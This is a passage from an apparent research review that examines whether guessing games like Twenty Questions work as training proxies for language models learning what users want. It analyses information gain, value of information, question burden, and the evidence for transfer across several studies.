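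The Qwen3-8B comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas the two Qwen3-30B questioners are separately trained versions. Training the Llama model with PAPRIKA, a method from Tajwar and colleagues, made its questions slightly more informative but did not increase its wins, even though the training had included a version of this game.

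Qwen3-8B without reasoning won only 8% of its games, even though it gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, which usually left little more than one city on the list. Pedrozo and colleagues conclude that reasoning leads to better questions, and the reasoning models did gain more information early in the game. But this model seems to have failed mainly because it did not name the city. That also lowers its bits per turn, because questions asked once only one city is left gain nothing and still count in the average.

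There are at least two possible reasons why the questioner did not name the city. It did not know that only 40 cities were possible, so answers that left only Osaka on the researchers' list might still have fitted Kobe or Kyoto. Any measure based on a list of candidates has this problem if the questioner doesn't know the list. The questioner's instructions also told it to avoid questions that reveal the specific target, which a model could take as a reason not to guess.

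The researchers also extracted the questions the reasoning models considered but did not ask. Qwen3-8B considered about 9.7 questions per turn and picked the most informative one 19% of the time, roughly twice as often as random choice would. The questions it asked gained 0.41 bits on average, compared with 0.94 for the best ones it considered. This gap probably overstates how much better it could have done, because the researchers identified the best question in hindsight. When the larger model was given the list, its best questions averaged 1.40 bits, although no yes/no question can have an expected gain above 1.

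### Scoring one short game

In the following invented game, the questioner asks a poor question, stops too early and misreads an answer. The questioner knows that the secret is one of eight equally likely animals: a shark, salmon, dolphin, seal, penguin, duck, turtle or crocodile. The secret is the crocodile, and all answers are true.

| Question | Answer | Animals left | Expected gain | Share of remaining uncertainty |
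|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a penguin? | no | 8 → 7 | 0.54 bits | 18% |
| Does it have gills? | no | 7 → 5 | 0.86 bits | 31% |
| Does it lay eggs? | yes | 5 → 3 | 0.97 bits | 42% |
| Does it have a shell? | no | 3 → 2 | 0.92 bits | 58% |

The questioner then guesses "dolphin" and loses. The first question was the poor one. Asking whether the animal is warm-blooded would have split the list evenly and removed one bit, or 33%, of the uncertainty. The questions about gills and a shell would then have been enough to identify the crocodile. The fourth question has a much higher percentage than the second mainly because it came later, so it is better to compare each question with the alternatives at the same point.

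The duck and the crocodile both fit all four answers, so final sufficiency is 0 and the questioner stopped too soon. It also misread the answers, because dolphins do not lay eggs. The table shows how the scores separate these two faults.

| After the fourth question, the questioner ... | Result | Final sufficiency | Fault at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| guesses "dolphin" | loss | 0 | early stop and misreading |
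| guesses "crocodile" | win | 0 | early stop, with a lucky guess |
| asks about feathers, then guesses "dolphin" | loss | 1 | misreading |
| asks about feathers, then guesses "crocodile" | win | 1 | none |

A developer can score longer games in the same way if the secrets come from a known list. A 20-question game with 405 candidates needs 8,100 labels, but a model can label all the candidates for one question in a single call, so each game takes about 20 calls. This is practical for a sample of a hundred games before and after training. The developer can then give both versions of the model the same finished dialogues to see whether training improved how it interprets answers. Comparing the next questions they ask from the same positions shows whether its questions improved too.

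## What guessing games leave out of finding out what a user wants

In Twenty Questions and in a conversation with a traveller, a questioner has to remember what the answers have ruled out, ask about something that divides the remaining possibilities, and use the answers in the final guess or booking. A model that does these things badly in the game will probably do them badly with users too, which is the main argument for using the game as a proxy.

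Models seem to lose track of earlier answers in both settings. In one game from Choudhury and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the secret was a man associated with civil rights, but then listed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis among its candidates. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) found similar faults when models gave personal advice. The most frequent mistakes were neglecting or contradicting a preference the user had already stated, and applying it only partly in the final answer.

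### One procedure for secrets and film tastes

BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged. As in the example with Obama and Presley, a program asks whichever of the model's proposed questions has the highest expected information gain. In Twenty Questions, the model lists about 15 candidates and about 15 questions on each turn. The program drops any candidate for which the model gives an earlier answer a probability below 20%, and keeps the rest for the next turn. If only one candidate is left, the program guesses it.

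The researchers tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, and told the questioner only which of the three kinds the secret was. These are the win rates for GPT-4o:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| BED-LLM, but keeping contradicted candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question by judgment | 70% | 50% | 42% |
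| Most even split of the candidates | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The second row is good evidence that tracking matters, because without the step that removes contradicted candidates, the same calculation did worse than plain prompting on animals and things. Averaged over all models and kinds of secret, BED-LLM beat plain prompting by 37.4 percentage points according to the paper's introduction, though averaging the results in its table gives about 40. BED-LLM is slower, taking about two and a half hours to play the 100 animal games with a 72-billion-parameter model, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting.

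Choudhury and colleagues then applied the method to film tastes. They took the real ratings of 200 people from the MovieLens database and had OpenAI's o3 describe each person's taste in a paragraph. A language model with this description played the user and answered five multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the simulated user rated them from 1 to 5.

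BED-LLM's recommendations got the highest ratings here too, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user came from different model families. But plain prompting came closer to it than in Twenty Questions. One likely reason is that a recommendation can be good without being exactly right, so a rough idea of someone's taste is enough to get decent ratings. Models have probably also been trained on many conversations about films, which contain the usual questions. The experiment shows that one procedure can help with both tasks, which is encouraging for using guessing games as a proxy, but it involved no training, so it didn't test whether skills learned in one task transfer to the other.

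### The game beside personal advice and summaries

Tsaknakis and colleagues compared the two kinds of task by giving the same four models a guessing game and two personalized tasks. In the game, the secret object comes from one of five topics, such as fruit or landmarks, with 20 objects in each. The questioner may or may not know the topic. In the advice task, a simulated user asks something like where to eat in Mumbai and has one to three unstated preferences. The model may ask up to ten questions, writes a full answer after each reply, and succeeds once an answer satisfies every preference. The summary task works the same way, with preferences about how to summarize a text. GPT-4o plays both the user and the judge.

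The table averages the paper's results over topics.

| Model | Game, topic known | Game, topic unknown | Advice, 1 preference | Advice, 3 preferences | Summary, 3 preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 39% | 85% | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 42% | 85% | 63% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 32% | 81% | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 47% | 78% | 52% | 76% |

When the topic is known, the game ranks the models in the same order as the advice task with three preferences. When the topic is unknown, Qwen is the best at the game but the worst at advice. Four models are too few to establish whether the two rankings are related, and all four are old and fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. Still, the table suggests that a developer should reveal the topic in the game, as someone asking for restaurants does.

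The averages hide large differences between topics. With three preferences, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 93% of medical conversations and 27% of shopping ones. Some of the medical successes may have required little questioning, since a sensible general answer can satisfy a preference the model never discovered. In a guessing game with many possible secrets, a player can rarely win without narrowing them down first.

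In one pair of conversations, the user wants a restaurant in Mumbai and avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asks about cuisine, then the style of restaurant, then dietary restrictions. Qwen asks about cuisine, regions of India, dishes from one region, and festivals before it asks about diet in its fifth question. Qwen narrowed the subject too early, like a Twenty Questions player who asks about breeds of dog before establishing that the secret is an animal.

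Judging success is harder for preferences than for names. GPT-4o was the judge in the advice task, and three Claude models found by majority vote that it had followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations. Each conversation ends the first time the judge accepts an answer, so GPT-4o has up to ten chances to accept a poor one by mistake.

### Several good answers, and wants that take shape

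Twenty Questions has one right answer, which the answerer knows from the start and may not change. Our traveller might be equally happy in Seville or Palermo, and might not know this before seeing both. A questioner trained to identify a single item could keep asking questions to decide between two options that suit the user equally well.

Vague wishes are harder still. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) studied descriptions such as "original", which for an essay could mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. They argue that users often have no fixed meaning in mind for a system to recover. People may discover what they mean only when they see the description applied to examples, and may then change their minds, so there is no correct answer to check a clarifying question against. In a preliminary study, people largely agreed on which descriptions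 were vaguer, and they interpreted those in more different ways. The researchers then built a system that asks about vague descriptions and turns the result into a formula the user can inspect and correct, and tried it with 32 people.

*DiscoverLLM* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier training methods, which assume that users already know fully what they want and just haven't said it. It draws on research into design and writing, where people often work out what they want by trying things.

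One way to help such users is to show them a draft. Tsaknakis and colleagues tried this in the summary task with two of their models. The model showed a summary along with each question, and the simulated user could comment on the summary instead of answering. The average success rate rose from 73% to 95%, while the average number of turns stayed about the same, at just under five. The drafts helped the models satisfy the simulated users' fixed preferences, but the test doesn't show whether drafts help people form new ones. A wrong guess in Twenty Questions gets only a "no", so the game teaches a questioner little about using drafts this way.

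A defender of the proxy can reply that many important facts about a user are as fixed as a secret word. The traveller, for example, knows that their child is four and their budget is 600 euros. Practice at finding out such facts is useful even if it doesn't help with vaguer wishes. This seems right to me, but it limits what we should expect from the training.

### Requests that need no questions

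A guessing game nearly always calls for questions, but a real request may already be clear enough to act on, even if some details are missing. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give the example of a group choosing an apartment without having said which of two options it prefers. If the same apartment comes out best either way, the assistant has no reason to ask. Their rule has three parts:

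- act if at least one choice is acceptable whatever the missing preference turns out to be;
- ask if every possibility has an acceptable choice but no single choice suits them all;
- propose the cheapest permitted change if nothing meets the requirements, since no answer about preferences would help.

The 4,320 tasks come in matched pairs, so the model should act in exactly half of them. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of all tasks, and 303 of its 321 errors were in tasks where it should have acted. It was wrong in 14% of those tasks and under 1% of the rest. Claude-5-Sonnet was wrong in 22% and 4%, respectively.

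The wording of the prompt explains much of this. On a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6-Astra got both tasks right in 77% of pairs with the original instructions, and in 98% when the instructions spelled out what each kind of answer had to contain. The experiment involved no training on games, so it doesn't show that guessing games cause needless questions. But a game that always begins with an unknown secret gives a model no practice in recognizing when it can act without asking.

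The best reply is that games teach a model when to stop, especially if each turn is penalized. Stopping too early can also be the bigger problem, as it was for several models in the logic tasks of Huang and colleagues, where some information was always missing. A training set probably needs some episodes where information is missing and some where it isn't, because a model that sees only one kind can do well by always asking or never asking.

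### Questions that take more effort than others

Twenty Questions counts every question as one turn, even though users find some questions harder to answer than others. A traveller can choose a window or aisle seat without thinking, but may have to consult the whole family before giving a budget.

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a burden each question puts on a user. A question scores 1 point, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is avoidable, for example because the user has already answered it or the assistant could look it up. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When an annotator saw a difference, they judged the conversation with the higher estimated burden to be more tiring 75% of the time.

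Avoidable questions accounted for nearly all of this. A score based only on them matched the annotators' judgments 73.6% of the time, while a score based on the number of words in the questions matched 56.7% of the time, close to chance. The annotators read the conversations but did not have to answer the questions themselves, so their judgments are indirect evidence of what users feel.

Guessing games teach part of how to find out what a user wants. Auzina and colleagues, for instance, penalize repeated questions. But the answerer in a game is the only source of information, so the questioner never learns to check an order history or a timetable before asking the user.

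Zhang and colleagues also tested how much eight models gained by asking simulated customers questions. Limiting the models to one question reduced the estimated cost by 73% but kept only 49% of the improvement from asking. A limit of two reduced the cost by 52% and kept 71% of the improvement, and a limit of three reduced it by 36% and kept 80%. Results varied widely between models. In telephone support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over asking none, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A model can also ask too much and still learn too little. In a shopping task with about seven unstated requirements, the models discovered only 31% of them even with no limit on questions.

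### What an answer is worth

The most important difference is probably that some mistakes matter far more to a user than others. Suppose the travel assistant doesn't know two things about a user. The user is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, and the wrong one causes a loss of 1. There is also a 10% chance that the user cannot travel on Sundays for religious reasons, in which case a Sunday booking causes a loss of 100. The assistant will book a Sunday flight unless it learns that the user cannot travel that day.

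| | Seat | Sunday travel |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the answer | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Expected loss without asking | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Expected loss after asking | 0 | 0 |
| Saved by asking | 0.5 | 10 |
| Saved, minus a question cost of 1 | −0.5 | 9 |

A questioner trained to gain as much information as possible would ask about the seat first, even though the question about Sunday is worth 20 times as much to the user. If answering a question takes the user 1 unit of effort, the assistant should pick a seat without asking.

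Decision theorists have used this idea since the 1960s and call it the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models:

value of a question = expected result of the best choice after the answer − expected result of the best choice now

The first term averages over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The assistant asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most. If no question's value exceeds its cost, the assistant acts.

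The figure of 10 for Sunday assumes that booking the Sunday flight is the assistant's "best choice now". Suppose it could book a Monday flight instead, which costs the user 3 more. If the assistant doesn't ask, Monday is the better choice, because its loss is a certain 3 and Sunday's expected loss is 10. If it asks, it needs the Monday flight only 10% of the time, so the expected loss falls to 0.3 and the question is worth 2.7. A cautious default can therefore replace much of the value of a question, and a guesser has no opportunity to learn this.

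A user's answer can also be useful in later tasks, while a secret word is useless once the game is over. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) considers assistants that serve the same person repeatedly and may ask about something the current task doesn't require. If the assistant remembers the seat preference for ten more flights, asking saves 0.5 on each of the 11 flights, or 5.5 in total, and is worth the effort.

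Information gain still has an advantage when many questions remain. With 16 equally likely secrets, any yes/no question that rules something out raises the chance of a correct next guess from 1/16 to 2/16, whether it splits the secrets 8/8 or 1/15. Judged only by the next guess, the two splits are equally good, but the even split is much better for the rest of the game. Expected information gain is higher for the even split, which is a good reason to use this measure in games, where all secrets are worth the same.

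### Changing the game

Dong and colleagues tested a version of Twenty Questions with different stakes and a penalty for each question. Identifying one of 100 animals is worth 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases is worth 10. They compared their method with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or stopping at a certain level of confidence, using the best setting of those rules for each penalty. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

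| Price per question | Value of information | Best other rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The method did well without any tuning when the penalty for each question was small. At the largest penalty, it still asked questions whose penalty outweighed their benefit. With accurate beliefs it would not have done this on average, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Its probabilities were indeed less reliable for diseases than for animals.

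Zhang and colleagues adapted this method with less success. Their version did not reduce the burden on users and slightly lowered the task score. However, it compared a question's estimated information gain with a threshold, so it did not account for the stakes.

The stakes in the game vary only between episodes. This can teach a model to keep asking questions for longer when more depends on the answer, but not to ask about the more important fact first, such as asking about Sunday before the seat. To teach that, a single episode needs several hidden facts, some of which matter more than others if the model gets them wrong. Dong and colleagues' flight-booking task comes closer to this, with a simulated user who cares about eight features to different degrees.

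*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* uses a version of Battleship to test how players choose between asking and acting. On each turn, the player either asks a yes/no question or shoots at a square, with at most 15 questions and 40 shots per game. People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game, while the weaker models used nearly all 15. Better questions helped the weaker models little until the player also acted well on the answers. When a program chose more informative questions for these models, their scores rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76.

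*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) describes the same choice in general terms, with a reward that shrinks as the model explores more before committing to an answer. *DiscoverLLM* provides simulated users who form their wishes during the conversation.

A developer could add several of these features to the small game described earlier:

- **Several acceptable secrets.** The answerer has a need, such as cutting bread, and the judge accepts any object that meets it. If 1,000 objects form 250 groups of four interchangeable ones, finding an acceptable object takes 8 bits instead of 10. A belief reward would have to add up the probabilities of all four names.
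- **Unequal losses.** The secret has a few hidden requirements, and the questioner knows how much it loses for missing each kind.
- **Priced questions.** A yes/no question costs 0.05 points and an open question costs 0.10, when a win is worth 1. Looking something up in a table costs nothing.
- **Episodes that need no questions.** In a quarter of the games, the opening description already identifies an acceptable object.

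Even a small penalty for each question can have a strong effect with GRPO. Suppose the opening description is sufficient and all 16 attempts in a group guess correctly, but half of them first ask one needless yes/no question. Those score 0.95, and the rest score 1.00. The average is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are −1 for the attempts that asked and +1 for those that didn't, as large as if half the group had lost and half had won. In groups with both wins and losses, the penalty hardly matters. The developer therefore has to include enough games in which guessing early loses, or the model may learn to stop asking questions.

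These additions make the game more like a real request, but they also make it harder to build and check, which reduces the advantage of using a game. It is also unclear whether they would help. Dong and colleagues, like the Battleship researchers, changed how existing models choose their questions without training them. No one seems to have trained one questioner on the ordinary game and another on a modified game, then compared how well they find out users' preferences.

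## Testing whether game training carries over to other tasks

Even for the ordinary game, the evidence that training carries over to users' requests is thin. Several studies report better scores on tasks that were absent from training, but a score can rise for reasons unrelated to what the game taught. A sound test of transfer needs four things:

1. Training on games only. If the training set also contains travel planning, it is unclear which part helped.
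2. The same model without game training, as a control. A comparison of two game-trained models shows which training was better, but both could be worse than the original model.
3. A preference task that was not in the training set, ideally one where the model has to use the answers in a final recommendation.
4. Enough test items to tell a real improvement from luck.

The last requirement is easy to underestimate. If two models each succeed in about half of *n* conversations, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of about √(2 × 0.25 / *n*). The table shows how many conversations each model needs for a given improvement to equal two standard errors.

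| True improvement | Conversations per model |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 50 |
| 10 points | 200 |
| 5 points | 800 |
| 3 points | about 2,200 |

Even at these sizes, about half of all tests would measure an improvement of less than two standard errors, because the measured improvement is as likely to be below the true one as above it. Testing both models on the same items and repeating each item several times makes the comparison more precise.

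The control model also has to be chosen carefully. In the Twenty Questions test by Auzina and colleagues, the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model won none of its 3,464 games. It probably had trouble with the format or the rules as well as with choosing questions. Training on almost any game would fix this, and the improvement would look like transfer if the next task used a similar format. A fairer control would get a few worked examples in its prompt, or a little training on the format alone.

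None of the three main studies meets all four requirements:

| Study | Games only | Untrained control | New preference task | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auzina and colleagues | yes | only on Twenty Questions | yes | 1,000 |
| Tajwar and colleagues, leaving out one group of tasks | no | yes | no | 100 settings for the main result |
| Qian and colleagues | no | yes, for one model size | partly | 40 and 41 |

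### From Twenty Questions to customer service and advice

Auzina and colleagues come closest, because they trained their questioners only on Twenty Questions. They then tested the questioners on four other tasks. Three are from the collection by Tajwar and colleagues: Guess My City, a murder mystery and customer service. The fourth, called user personalization, uses a refined version of the STaR-GATE dataset with newly generated users.

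In the personalization task, a simulated user with a hidden persona makes a vague request, such as for help with a budget. One example persona is a solitary taxidermist in Mumbai who has an irregular income and secretly keeps a ledger of unsolved crimes. The questioner asks three questions and then writes an answer of 100 to 150 words. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the user and grades the answer from 1 to 10 for how well it suits the persona.

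These are the leads of ΔBelief-RL, which rewards questions that raise the model's belief in the secret, over StarPO, which rewards the conversation as a whole:

| Task | Test items | Lead with 1.7B model | Lead with 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess My City | 185 | 3.6 points | 12.6 points |
| Murder mystery | 50 | 24.5 points | 28.5 points |
| Customer service | 200 | 5.06 points | 11.13 points |

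The paper reports an improvement in personalization of up to 15% over existing methods, but doesn't state in the text whether this is relative. If it is, a 15% improvement would raise an answer's score from 6 to 6.9.

The larger model's leads are unlikely to be due to chance. If each model had attempted each item once, the standard error would be about 5 points for cities and customer service and 10 points for the murder mystery. The models had several attempts per item, so the actual uncertainty is smaller. The smaller model's leads on cities and customer service are less certain because they are no larger than these standard errors.

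But StarPO also trained on Twenty Questions. Outperforming it shows that models learn more from one reward than from the other, but not whether either model is better at customer service than it was before it played any games.

The model trained only on demonstrations is a better control for reinforcement learning, because it is the same model just before that stage. ΔBelief-RL beat it on both the city game and the murder mystery, and the researchers report better results than existing methods on the two practical tasks. Reinforcement learning on one game therefore seems to have improved performance on others.

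The comparison leaves out the original Qwen3 model, for which the paper reports only Twenty Questions results, in its appendix. Before reinforcement learning, the questioner was trained to imitate 562 games of yes/no questions played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which may have made it worse at open conversation. If so, part of the later gain could come from recovering skills that the original model already had. Testing the original model on the same 1,000 requests would settle this with little extra work.

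The four tasks also differ in how much they resemble a conversation with a user. Guess My City is nearly the same game as Twenty Questions with a different kind of secret, and Auzina and colleagues think this is why the demonstrations-only model did well on it. Customer service is less like the game. Tracking down a worn engine mount takes useful questions, but the fault doesn't depend on the customer's tastes.

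The murder mystery produced the largest margins and is probably the least relevant. A case has at most five suspects, so a random accusation succeeds at least one time in five. The questioner can also make up evidence. In one printed game, the StarPO model says that the victim's journal mentions a rival trader named Kazi, who is not in the scenario, and the model running the game works Kazi into the story. In another, the demonstrations-only model repeats nearly the same sentences about the housekeeper until the game accepts them as an accusation. She is the culprit, but neither conversation shows much skill at asking questions.

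That leaves personalization, the largest of the four tests with 1,000 requests, as the real preference task. It measures only part of the skill, because the prompt tells the questioner to ask exactly one open question at a time about the user's preferences, each on a different subject from the earlier ones. The model never has to decide whether to ask, what kind of question to use or when to stop. A bare model might do fairly well with this prompt, which is another reason to include it in the comparison.

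### Leaving out one kind of task

Tajwar and colleagues designed a test that included the missing control. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with their PAPRIKA method on nine of their ten task groups, tested it on the tenth, and compared it with the original Llama. They repeated this with different groups left out.

The clearest result comes from a task called a bandit, after the slot machine. In the test version, each of five buttons gives a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. The model makes 20 presses, sees after each one whether it got a reward, and then names the best button. The best button gives a reward between 60% and 70% of the time, and the others at most 40%. After training on the other nine groups, the model named the right button in 62.25% of attempts, up from 42.25%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

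Tajwar and colleagues used 100 settings of the buttons, with four attempts at each. Even if we count the four attempts at each setting as one, the gain is nearly three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Pressing each button four times reveals something about all of them, but a better player soon drops the poor ones and uses the remaining presses on the two or three that might be best. The transfer is interesting because this is similar to using questions on the candidates that are still possible.

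Part of the gain may come from learning the reply format rather than from better choices. In the bandit task, as in Wordle and Mastermind, the model has to write its reasoning and its choice between particular markers, and a badly formatted reply counts as a failure. Practice on the other games teaches this format. The paper does not separate formatting failures from wrong choices, so it is unclear how much this contributed.

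The gain was minimal on Mastermind, the game with a four-digit code. This is surprising because Mastermind is also a guessing game and looks more like Twenty Questions than the bandit task does. Perhaps the hard part of Mastermind is combining the answers logically, which practice on word games does little to improve. A developer can't assume that training will carry over from one task to another just because they look alike.

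Tajwar and colleagues make a similar point, and acknowledge that performance on some tasks may not improve or may even get worse. They expect transfer to improve as the number of training groups grows. The trained model was also tested on an older version of the bandit task, which has more buttons and a score based on lost payouts. It beat the original model only when there were few buttons. Results can also differ when a familiar game has new rules. PAPRIKA did not help Llama win more games in Pedrozo and colleagues' version of Guess My City.

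For customer service, the group closest to helping a real user, the paper's text gives no separate figure when that group is left out. A figure would still not isolate the effect of guessing games, because the training would include seven other groups as well. The paper's list of training data shows how they are mixed:

| Training data without customer service | Games to imitate | Pairs of better and worse games |
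|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | 6,257 | 1,259 |
| Guess My City | 2,576 | 479 |
| The other seven groups | 6,881 | 2,919 |
| Share from the two guessing games | 56% | 37% |

The two guessing games supply a large part of the data, so they may well account for much of any improvement. But a model trained only on the other seven groups might do just as well. A developer could test this by training one model on the two guessing games, another on the other seven groups and a third on all nine, using the same number of games for each.

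The researchers also tested another explanation, that any practice with long conversations would help. They trained the same Llama model on 100,000 ordinary conversations between people and GPT-4, and it became much worse at all the tasks. The researchers suggest that ordinary conversations reward coherence more than gathering information. The result is evidence against the idea that more conversation is enough, but the drop was so severe that this training may have damaged the model.

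PAPRIKA barely changed the model's scores on standard tests. Its score went from 46.7 to 46.2 on knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and from 84.4 to 85.4 on following instructions (IFEval). But these tests would not show whether the model had started asking needless questions, the side effect a user would be most likely to notice.

### From travel planning to a guessing game

Qian and colleagues provide evidence that runs partly in the opposite direction. Their UserRL project has eight environments with simulated users, and five of them were used for training:

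- **Travel:** find out a user's preferences and recommend a booking.
- **Turtle soup:** hear the outline of a strange story and uncover the hidden explanation by asking questions that get the answer "yes", "no" or "maybe".
- **Function:** work out the hidden rule that maps a set of numbers to a result.
- **Tools:** carry out a customer's request by talking to the customer and using software.
- **Persuasion:** change a user's mind about a controversial statement.

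The other three were held out. One is a guessing game in which the user thinks of an entity and the model asks yes/no questions about it. Another, the intent task, starts with a vague request and scores the model for asking about details the request leaves out. In the last, the model answers general questions using a search engine.

Training a model to find out travel preferences should also make it better at guessing an entity if both tasks depend on the same skill. These results are for the 4-billion-parameter model, the only size for which the paper reports scores both before and after training. The four trained versions differ in how the method assigned credit to each turn and how it scored the whole conversation.

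| Qwen3-4B | Travel (trained) | Entity guessing (held out) | Intent (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.141 | 0.488 (20 of 41) | 1.740 |
| Equal credit, discounted sum | 0.509 | 0.610 (25 of 41) | 1.808 |
| Exponential credit, discounted sum | 0.508 | 0.634 (26 of 41) | 1.738 |
| Reward-to-go credit, discounted sum | 0.463 | 0.463 (19 of 41) | 1.598 |
| Equal credit, plain sum | 0.446 | 0.488 (20 of 41) | 1.715 |

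Equal credit with a discounted sum had the best overall average, and it raised the guessing score from 0.488 to 0.610, or from 20 to 25 correct guesses out of 41. With so few items, the standard error is about 0.08 for each score and 0.11 for the difference, so a gain of 0.12 could easily be chance. Two of the other versions did no better than the untrained model, and the four versions averaged 22.5 correct guesses.

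The intent task gives even less evidence that the training carries over. The same version improved from 1.74 to 1.81, but the other three scored lower than the untrained model, one of them only slightly. The four trained versions average 1.71, slightly below the untrained model's 1.74. The paper doesn't report the spread of these scores, but if single conversations typically differ from the average by 0.5, each average over 40 requests has a standard error of 0.08, which is larger than the 0.07 gain.

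The intent score is based on a list of details missing from each request. For the travel request at the start of this report, the list might include the budget and the number of travellers. A language model decides which of the listed details a question addresses. A very important detail earns 1 point, a moderately important one 0.7 and a minor one 0.4. The program subtracts 0.2 for each additional detail covered by the same question. A gain of 0.07 is about a sixth of the points for one minor detail.

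The simulated user does not know what is on the list, and the model never has to produce a booking or any other result. The task tests whether a model asks about the right subjects but not whether it uses the answers well, so it only partly meets the requirement for a new preference task.

Any gain on the held-out tasks could also come from learning to use the interface. In all eight environments, the model acts through a tool with up to three options: talk to the user, search, or submit an answer. Qian and colleagues found that even strong models had trouble using it correctly. GPT-4o-mini guessed only 2 of the 41 entities, although it won around 40% of games in the study by Tsaknakis and colleagues without knowing the topic. The untrained Qwen3-4B earned its last reward after 2.3 turns on average, compared with 6.1 after training, so part of the training probably taught the model to keep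 using the tool.

Training made almost no difference on the general questions, where the untrained model was already good. The version with the best average answered 108 of 125 correctly, one more than the untrained model.

This study has a more basic limitation for a developer who wants to know whether games help with preferences. Its training set included both conversations about travel preferences and turtle soup, a game of yes/no questions. Even a large gain on the intent task could have come from the travel conversations, and a large gain at guessing entities could have come from turtle soup.

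### Good guessers and good listeners

If guessing and finding out what users want rely on the same skill, models that are good at one should tend to be good at the other, whatever their training. The same results can also be used to check this, and the table lists the seven models that Qian and colleagues tested without training them. These models were in use in 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

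| Model | Entity guessing | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 | 1.590 |
| GPT-4o | 0.854 | 1.898 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.634 | 1.685 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.585 | 1.700 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.561 | 1.830 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.488 | 1.740 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.049 | 0.250 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best guesser by a small margin, but it scored lower on intent than every other model here except GPT-4o-mini, and lower than all eight trained versions in the paper. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored higher on intent despite identifying only about half as many entities. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

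Seven models are too few to show that the skills are unrelated, and most of the intent scores are close together. The scoring also deducts points for each extra detail a question asks about, which may have lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score if it tends to ask about several at once, although many users would be glad to settle two small details in one reply. Guessing entities also depends heavily on general knowledge, which large commercial models have more of, while listing the missing details for a trip requires only common sense.

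The table compares different models, so it can't show what training does to any one of them. Practice at guessing could still improve the questions a model asks users. But the table is a good reason not to choose a model or checkpoint by its guessing-game score alone.

### Training on preferences directly

A developer could also skip the game and train a model on simulated users with preferences. STaR-GATE (Andukuri et al., 2024) is an early example. Its name combines two earlier ideas: the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), in which a model learns from its own best attempts, and generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model asks users questions to find out what they want.

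Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, describe how this kind of training works. It uses three models:

- An oracle knows both the request and the user's persona, and writes an ideal answer.
- A role-player knows the persona too, and replies to questions as the user.
- The questioner sees only the request and has to find out the rest.

STaR-GATE scores each conversation by how probable the ideal answer is under a fixed copy of the model that has read the conversation. Suppose a user who likes complicated worlds and scientific reasoning asks for a book. The questioner asks what kind of stories the user enjoys in one conversation, and whether the user prefers paperbacks in another. If the log probability of the ideal answer is −40 after the first conversation and −46 after the second, the answer is about 400 times as probable after the first. STaR-GATE then trains the questioner to imitate the highest-scoring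 conversations.

Dou and Liu argue that imitation alone does not discourage irrelevant questions, such as the one about paperbacks. Their method generates ten conversations for each combination of request and persona, and trains the questioner to prefer the best to the worst with direct preference optimization, as PAPRIKA does with games. They train the questions and the final answers with separate weights:

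loss = (question loss + λ × answer loss) / (1 + λ)

If λ is 1, the two count equally, and if it is 3, the final answer makes up three quarters of the total. The reported improvement over earlier methods on standard preference tasks is 9.32%. GPT-4 compared the final answers in every order to cancel out any preference for the one that came first.

A model can give a better final answer because it asked better questions or because it made better use of the replies. Dou and Liu therefore also measure the probability that the untrained model assigns to the ideal answer after reading the conversation. The untrained model is the same in every case, so this score depends only on the conversation. A test of game training could use the same measure to check whether the questions have improved.

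This measure is very similar to the belief reward in ΔBelief-RL, except that ΔBelief-RL scores each question separately and uses a one-word answer instead of a paragraph. Auzina and colleagues say their method could work for any task where the correct outcome is available during training. A developer who has ideal answers for simulated travellers could therefore try the belief reward directly on those answers, without a guessing game. The method would still be weak on requests with several good answers.

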